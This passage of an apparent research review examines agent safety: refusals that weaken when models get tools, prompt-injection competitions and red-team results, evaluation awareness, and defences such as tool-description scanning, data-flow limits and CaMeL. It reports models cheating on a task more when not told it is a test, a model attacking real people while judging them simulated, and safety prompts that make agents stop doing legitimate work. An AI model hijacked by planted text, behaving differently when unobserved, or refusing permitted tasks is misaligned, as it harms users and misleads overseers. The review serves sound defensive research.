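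The study also shows that a model can avoid a tool and still respond harmfully. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often gave a harmful answer from memory, and in total it answered 67.2% of the requests harmfully. A test that scored only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest model, even though it was one of the least safe.

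### How system prompts and blocking changed the results

Cartagena and Teixeira added one of two short passages to the neutral system prompt. The safety version told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. The other told it to call tools proactively.

| Hostile runs without a forbidden call | Safety prompt | Neutral prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
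| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 31% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 30% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 23% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 21% | 50% |

GPT-5.2's rate varied by 57 points depending on the prompt, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models under the neutral prompt. A published rate for an agent therefore means little unless the system prompt is published with it.

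The safety prompt worked mostly by stopping the models from using tools. GPT-5.2 made no tool calls in 22% of runs with the neutral prompt and in 67% with the safety prompt. When it did call a tool, it acted safely only slightly more often, 15% of the time compared with 11%. Avoiding tools is an improvement if the user is hostile, but an agent that stops working whenever it reads a warning would frustrate other users.

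DeepSeek V3.2 reacted in the opposite way to the other five models. It used tools less when the prompt encouraged tool use, and the share of its runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain this. Among the runs with a tool call, the share that were safe rose by only eight percentage points.

Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks in all six models. With the neutral prompt, leaks fell by between 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 points for GLM-4.7. Blocking had no detectable effect on how many runs included an attempt at a forbidden call, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that it catches bad calls without deterring them. However, their test could hardly have detected deterrence, because a model learned about the blocking only when a call failed, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. To test deterrence, researchers would have to warn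 the model beforehand or count its later attempts separately.

### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) added the missing chat test. It used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. Each set made the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus extra pressure on the model to comply. Half of the sets were harmful, so each of five open models was tested on 384 harmful requests. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

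The paper's main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. With ordinary tool prompts, this rate ranged from 10% to 52%. The last column shows the unsafe rate for requests the model did not refuse in chat, calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
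|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

For every model, a refusal in chat was associated with a lower risk of an unsafe tool call. The risk was about half as high when Llama and Gemma had refused, but for Qwen it fell only from 62% to 52%. Refusals therefore carry over in part, and a company that assumed they carried over fully would badly underestimate Qwen's risk.

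Command R7B's low rates reflect how rarely it calls tools in general. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called a tool on 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The extra pressure had a much smaller effect than the switch from chat to tools. It raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, but did not raise the other models' rates. A system prompt with safety reminders helped all five models, some much more than others. Gemma's rate fell from 25% with a neutral prompt to 3%, while Qwen's fell from 63% to 39% and Mistral's barely changed.

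The main weakness of the comparison is that the chat and tool prompts were worded differently. The chat version never mentioned tools, while the tool versions named specific ones. Some refusals may therefore have disappeared because of the new wording and not because the model could act. Sending the tool wording to a model without tools would have separated the two effects.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to that test, using harmful tasks from AgentHarm. Rewording the requests as agent tasks did not weaken refusals. Qwen3-8B refused 97.1% of the originals and 99.0% of the reworded versions, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% and 96.3%. Refusal rates fell once the models had tools, and fell further when the system prompt also told them to act. This supports Gupta and colleagues' interpretation, at least for small open models. Dummy tools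 alone made little difference to the larger 2024 models in Kumar and colleagues' study.

### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, x. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, then took the difference. Scaled to a length of one, it gives a direction, r. The refusal signal for a new prompt is how far its own list points that way:

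s = r · x

The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in every model except Llama, one of the five tested. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. In a random pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run would have the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model.

This shows that the signal and the behaviour go together, but not that one causes the other. To test for a cause, the researchers restored the signal in each tool run to its level in the matching chat run:

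x′ = x + (s in chat − s with tools) r

If the signal was 8 in chat and 3 with tools, for example, they added five units along r and left the rest of x unchanged. Restoring the signal stopped 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R7B and 90% in Gemma, so the weaker signal doesn't fully explain them. Most of those runs became safe only because the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe.

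The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts much more than what the model then does. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal may also depend on directions, layers or text positions that their change didn't touch. The direction may not measure refusal cleanly either, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more chat requests rather than fewer. Llama's result is especially uncertain because its unsafe rate before the change was 61% in this experiment but 29% in the main test.

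Strengthening the signal further isn't a practical safeguard yet. At the highest strength that left Qwen's output coherent, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24%, but tool use for legitimate requests also fell, from 66% to 48%. In Mistral, a mild increase cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing legitimate tool use, so small adjustments may be worth pursuing.

### Can training on text refusals help?

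Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model chooses its words and its tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly affects the words. Part of their evidence is that GPT-5.2 sometimes masked personal data in its reply while putting the real values in a tool call. If the two processes were fully separate, training a model to refuse in text would not affect its tool calls.

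Nawal and colleagues ran a small pilot to test whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training examples contained no tool calls, and the harmful ones did not overlap with the test.

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before training | After training | Use of the tool for summaries after training |
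|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 51% | 95–99% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84% | 30% | 95–99% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90% | 28% | 95–99% |

Text training clearly carried over to tool calls in these three models. It damaged legitimate tool use in the other four. After training, Llama 3.2 3B made the call for only 81% of the summaries, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped making it, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once and used the same settings for all of them, so different settings might have changed which models succeeded.

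The pilot shows that refusals in chat and in tool calls are connected, at least in those three models, but only loosely. Before this training, the models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. The share was zero for Mistral-7B and almost 47% for Mistral Nemo, the model that improved most. The tool only read a page, so these calls did no direct harm. Nobody has shown that the same training would stop an agent from sending a payment.

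### Newer models and complete agents

The most recent results for large commercial models show a much smaller loss of refusals than Kumar and colleagues found. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (October 2026) tested harmful requests on models that accept images as well as text. On average, commercial models failed to refuse 22.1% of the time without tools and 26.3% with them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. Open models did worse, rising from 40.7% to 47.7%.

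Every model in that study got worse on every set of requests, so the effect hasn't disappeared. The small increase doesn't prove that training has improved since 2024, because the tasks, tools and scoring differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since Opus 4.6.

A complete agent can be safer than its underlying model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with scientific agents built on them. On 50 harmful requests, with an automated attacker trying to elicit harmful answers, GPT-5.2 alone refused 10%, and the attacks succeeded 56% of the time. Inside the CACTUS agent, the same model refused 40%, and the success rate fell to 36%. Another agent, DrugAgent, explicitly refused only 8.7% of requests but gave harmful answers to just 1.3%, so its refusal rate alone would make it look far more dangerous than it was.

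An agent's design can also make refusal difficult. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful request when they had no explicit safety step and no refusal action to choose. With both additions, they refused more than 90% of harmful requests and still completed 93% and 99% of legitimate tasks. GPT-4o had refused about half of AgentHarm's requests when run in a simpler agent, so its failure to refuse here was due more to the agent's design than to the model.

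Refusal rates also depend on when they are measured, because an agent may start a task and refuse halfway through. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found much higher refusal rates over complete tasks than at the first step. Testing only the first step would have made these agents look less safe than they were. However, a late refusal is only useful if the agent hasn't already done the damage. Four of the open models never refused.

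### Does the ranking of models carry over?

Even if every model gets worse with tools, chat scores can still identify the best one as long as the ranking stays the same. In AgentHarm's small comparison, the four models ranked the same in chat and as agents, but the order changed when the researchers added a standard jailbreak, a text meant to override the model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, Claude 3 Opus refused every request in chat but only 68.2% as an agent, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 72.7% in chat and 90.9% as an agent.

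In Gupta and colleagues' study, chat scores would have been almost useless for choosing a model. Llama and Qwen refused nearly the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made almost twice as many unsafe calls. Across the five models, the correlation between the chat and tool-call rankings was about −0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Five models are far too few to estimate it precisely, and Command R7B's reluctance to use tools distorts the tool-call ranking. Cartagena and Teixeira didn't test their six models in chat, so their results can't add to this evidence.

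Chat scores may still help rule out a model that refuses almost nothing, but they are a poor way to choose between models with similar scores, which is often the choice a developer faces.

### Does chat safety predict resistance to third-party text?

All of these comparisons measure misuse, because the user made the harmful request. Gupta and colleagues state that their setup can't produce an indirect injection. None of the studies here ran a direct test, which would give the same models a chat test and a set of attacks through tool descriptions or results, then check whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other.

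Models that refuse more harmful requests in chat may also be better at resisting planted instructions. A company that invests heavily in refusals may also train its models against planted instructions, and better judgement could improve both skills. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* offers indirect support, because its safety step made the agents better at both refusing harmful requests and resisting planted instructions. But the researchers changed the agents' design, so their result doesn't show that a model's existing chat score predicts how well it resists planted instructions.

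One comparison across studies suggests the opposite. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of AgentHarm's harmful requests in 2024, the second-lowest rate of 15 models. Yet in Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 test, attacks on it succeeded slightly less often than attacks overall. A model that refuses almost no harmful requests can apparently still be about average at ignoring planted text. This comparison covers only one model, and AgentHarm measures refusals in agent tasks rather than in chat.

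*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition, found that resistance to these attacks depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. That fits the idea that companies can train specifically for resistance. But the competition scored only attacks through third-party text, so its results don't show whether this resistance is related to refusals in chat.

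A study would need to test about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the two scores. Models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so the true number is probably higher.

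## Competitions, laboratory reports and government tests

Governments and companies invite people to attack agents, or they build programs that write new attacks, to find out what an attacker who adapts to an agent's responses could achieve.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an early test of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. The target was an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. In the office environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The two organizations then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on the rest,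 where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they weren't specific to one set of tasks. The original 11% had made the model look far more resistant than it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but developers could overestimate any model's resistance in the same way if they test it only on old attacks.

CAISI also compared five goals an attacker might have, from getting the agent to send a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely by goal. Attackers often got the agent to run a malicious program but succeeded much less often at large-scale theft.

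### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people win prizes for making agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first large one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers its successor, which allowed only attacks through third-party text.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
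|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke one of its rules | In most scenarios, the agent did the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user |

Every model in both competitions failed at least once. Between 3% and 4% of attacks succeeded in each competition, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the second competition used newer models and a stricter definition of success.

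In the first competition, participants could attack directly, by writing the user's messages, or indirectly, by planting text in data the agent read.

| Goal of the attack, spring 2025 | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are shares of user sessions, which is presumably why they are higher than the share of attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, and the gap was widest for actions. Agents could therefore resist a hostile user fairly well and still be easy to hijack through indirect attacks. The two kinds of attack weren't compared under matched conditions, though, because participants chose which attacks to try and some scenarios may have suited one kind better. The direct attacks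 also targeted agents with tools, so their success rate doesn't measure how the models behave in an ordinary chat.

In the second competition, the hostile text was in a tool's result, a file or a web page. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. They didn't see the full tool definitions and couldn't change them, so the competition didn't cover tool poisoning.

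Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the final results and Opus in 13 of them.

The rule about hiding the attack lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions passed that check, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% are more relevant to a company worried about stolen files, because they include thefts that the agent mentions in its reply.

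The published rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners and people trying out first drafts, although a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than the average, so the researchers go too far when they describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Their reason is that real attackers would know much less about the conversation.

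Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agents. The bounty's results should be more useful to people choosing a product, because it tests finished agents.

### Attacks that work on several models

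After the second competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in spring 2025. They also found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that some attacks work so widely because models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

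A tester who develops attacks on a cheap open model and then tries them on a stronger one will probably see most of them fail, even if the stronger model is unsafe. Developing the attacks on the strongest model available is better. Attackers can do this too, since anyone can usually buy access to a leading model.

The reruns also show some progress. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap somewhat overstates the progress, because the set included attacks that the researchers had selected for their success against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

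### What happens over many attempts

An attacker who can send Dana one calendar invitation can usually send a hundred. If each has a 1% chance of hijacking her assistant and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, because some agents and tasks are much easier to attack than others. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every scenario carries the same small risk, or that a few scenarios are very easy to attack and the rest are safe.

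| How the 1% average arises | Scenarios beaten after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% risk per attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% risk, the others none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One scenario in 100 always fails, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All three agents would get the same score in a test with one attempt per scenario. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat attempts within each scenario and publish how the rate rises with the number of attempts.

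Published results fall between these extremes. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost exactly 100%, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working however often the testers repeated them.

In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, VentureBeat reported. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level by about the eighth. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards.

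Attackers can also learn from each failure, as the automated attacker did in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But a defender who notices the first few attempts can block the sender, and laboratory tests usually leave this out. For an attack that works 1% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success can therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

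### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model that describes how they tested it. Recent cards report much lower success rates for prompt injection than the 2025 studies did. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of one card, reports that attacks from the spring 2025 competition succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time in April 2026, and almost never even with 100 attempts. When Zou and colleagues first tested that competition's best attacks, a single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model.

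The newer Claude Opus 5 did similarly well. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Some of this improvement may be specific to familiar attacks. After the late 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models so they could make the models more robust. This will probably raise scores on benchmarks built from similar attacks more than it improves resistance to new ones. The regular competitions reduce this problem by collecting new attacks.

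OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarises the August 2026 results for GPT-5.6. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In OpenAI's indirect tests, where the hostile text arrived through a tool, attacks had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

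Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. The attacks and environments probably differed, so the exact ratio means little, but indirect attacks also succeeded more often in the spring 2025 competition. A company that looked only at the direct result would think its agent almost immune, even though about one in 27 indirect attacks succeeded.

TechRepublic lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as places where injected instructions can appear. Neither that list nor Gray Swan's late 2025 competition included tool descriptions. This is a serious gap for anyone who uses MCP, because Syed and Yasaei found that, in models specialised for tool use, the same instruction can work far more often in a tool's description than in its output. Shaikh and Montaruli tested poisoned descriptions on large commercial models, but only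 with fixed attacks. A competition in which people write and revise tool descriptions would fill the gap.

### Chat scores in the same documents

System cards also report how often a model responds harmlessly to dangerous requests in chat, so readers can check whether the two kinds of safety improve together. They did not improve together in Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026) compares with Opus 5 and other models.

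| What Anthropic tested | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in chat | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 |
| Malicious requests to an agent, without production safeguards | Lowest refusal rate of the models tested |
| Prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5 in every reported test |

The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so its injection record isn't uniformly better. Even so, a prediction based on the chat score would have wrongly suggested a small decline in the injection test results. The results fit the distinction between misuse and hijacking, because both measures that declined involve a user who wants the harm.

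OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in both chat and agent tests of misuse. Chat and agent results can therefore improve together, but this comparison doesn't cover planted text.

Chat scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved its responses. An agent built on the same model through its API won't have those instructions unless the developer adds similar ones.

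Developers choose which tests to run and publish, which is a reason to prefer results on outside benchmarks such as Gray Swan's. But they also publish unflattering results, as the Opus 5.5 card shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and advises readers to consider such results alongside evidence that the model knew it was being tested.

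### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is harder to assume when the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

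In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect more directly by examining its models' internal states during safety audits. Its method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

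*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task, with no planted instructions.

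Nobody has published a comparable experiment on prompt injection, but a hypothetical example shows how far laboratory results could understate the risk. Suppose an agent follows planted instructions in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of laboratory runs, the measured rate is about 1.4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real sessions, the rate in use is nearly 10%. The tester could look separately at the laboratory runs in which the agent didn't suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would include only 40 of them. Four failures in 40 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

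A model's suspicion that it is being tested might matter less when testing for injection than for cheating. A strange instruction in an email can make a model suspect a test, but it would look just as strange in a real attack, and caution would be right in both cases. The greater concern is a model that recognises a test from invented names, empty mailboxes or simulated tools, because real sessions don't contain those cues. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic data and measure it by running the same scenario with and without the cues.

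A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

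Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. A model that sends a private file to a stranger it thinks is fictional could make the same mistake with a real one. Passing a test is less informative, since a model that refuses because it has recognised the test may not refuse in a real user's mailbox.

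## Defences that have been tested, and who is expected to provide them

A model that resists planted instructions in a laboratory may still follow them in a real mailbox, so developers often add defences around the model. Most of these defences have a drawback for the user, usually that the agent can no longer complete some tasks.

### Scanning tool descriptions

A host can check each tool description for suspicious wording before the model reads it. None of the frameworks in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* did so, so Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner. It flags any description that reads like an instruction, contains encoded text or exceeds 500 characters.

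The scanner rejected 20 of the study's 45 attack scenarios (44%) and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%) from ten public servers. Six of those nine merely named another tool on the same server, which honest developers do to help the model pick the right one. The scanner's rule about wording caught all 20 of the rejected attacks, and the other two rules added only false alarms.

If hostile descriptions are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 descriptions are hostile and the scanner catches 44% of them. It would flag about four hostile descriptions and 71 harmless ones. A company's security team could review 75 alarms, but a user who got one false alarm for every 14 tools would probably start ignoring the alarms.

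Better rules could improve these numbers only to a limited extent, because a scanner that reads only descriptions can't catch hostile text elsewhere, such as in a tool's results. Scanning is still worth doing because it needs no model and adds almost no delay, but a clean scan doesn't show that a server is safe.

### Fingerprinting approved descriptions

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the host stores a checksum of a tool's description when the user approves the tool and later checks that it still matches. The host doesn't have to understand the text, so an attacker can't hide a change with clever wording. If the checksum also covers the tool's schema, pinning detects parameters added after approval. It doesn't detect descriptions that were hostile from the start, hostile text in tool results, or changes to a server's code that leave the description and schema the same.

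None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares one tool list with the next. All of them request the list at most once per session, so the host would have to keep its fingerprints between sessions.

The researchers recommend fingerprinting but didn't test it. Comparing fingerprints is reliable, so the value of this defence depends mostly on how people respond to the alerts. Kraishan's registry study suggests that most alerts would probably concern routine updates. A company can reduce the work by having one reviewer approve each new version for everyone, but a private user has nobody to delegate it to.

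### Restricting data flows between servers

A host can also control whether data from one server may influence a call to another. Maloyan and Namiot tested this control on three models from 2024, using attacks that spread between servers, and measured its benefits and drawbacks.

| Rule for data crossing between servers | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
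| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user lowered the attack success rate by 29.6 percentage points and the task completion rate by 6.8. A complete ban lowered the attack success rate by another 23 points and task completion by another 25.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile for most users, but a ban makes sense only where a leak would be much worse than a failed task. Newer models may start from a much lower attack success rate, which would reduce the benefit of both defences without necessarily reducing the number of tasks lost.

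The researchers also tested a system prompt rule against passing data between servers without confirmation. This lowered the rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%, since the model still had to apply the rule while reading hostile text.

Their full proposal, AttestMCP, combines control over data flows with server certificates and signed messages. It cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message. However, its effect on task completion is unclear. By default, AttestMCP is supposed to prompt the user before data crosses between servers, a setting that gave an attack success rate of 31.7% in the table above. Yet the paper reports 8.7% for AttestMCP on these attacks, the same as for a complete ban on such transfers. If the test used a complete ban, the matching task completion rate is 61.8%, not the 87.4% that the paper cites. Maloyan and Namiot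 also didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader extension of MCP that adds verified identities for every participant, access policies and audit logs. It supports the proposal with practical examples and a list of which control addresses which threat.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, prevents text from tool results from adding steps to the agent's plan. It works as follows:

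1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that specifies which tools to call.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the tools' results where the planning model can't read them.
3. If a step requires understanding outside text, such as finding a date in an email, a second model reads it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and can check it against a policy before each tool call.

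Suppose Dana asks her assistant to email Omar the times she's free next week. The program looks up her calendar, has the second model turn the results into a sentence, and sends the sentence to Omar. An instruction planted in a calendar invitation reaches only the second model, so it could make the sentence false, but it can't add another email or change the recipient.

This protection doesn't extend to tool poisoning, because CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted. The planning model would read the false claim in the unit converter's description and could write the outside address into the program. CaMeL also needs complete descriptions, since the planning model has to know the format of a tool's results before it sees any. An MCP host that used CaMeL would therefore rely on strangers to write complete and honest descriptions.

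In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with CaMeL's policies switched off. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of the paper, also helped design CaMeL.

Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for those two newer models. A developer using GPT-5.5 would therefore accept substantially lower task completion with no measured benefit against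 these fixed attacks. The reason to use CaMeL with that model would be protection against attackers who adapt.

The few successful attacks against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' records and another sent a summary to a colleague. Text planted in the records didn't affect the first agent's plan. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the second agent, whose planning model treated it as an instruction and emailed the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions, after which no attack in the benchmark succeeded. The fix lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

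An attacker can also corrupt the facts an agent relies on without giving it any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested three versions of CaMeL against this kind of attack.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict policies | 0% |

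Separating the plan from the data stopped only about half of these attacks, because a correct plan can still use a false value. The strict version also tracks when an untrusted value determines which step runs next. Its 0% result depends on precise policies, and the researchers caution that complete ones are much harder to write in real deployments.

### Defences that leave the model in charge

Lighter-weight defences let the model keep planning as it reads. Some mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, and others remove passages that look like instructions. *AutoDojo* compared several of these with CaMeL and other designs that restrict the agent's actions. Its attacker was a language model that revised the hostile text up to six times, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. *AutoDojo* placed this text in tool results, not tool descriptions.

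The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Some figures in the first two rows come from adding up the paper's results for separate groups of tasks.

| Defence | How it works | User tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of revised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
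| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
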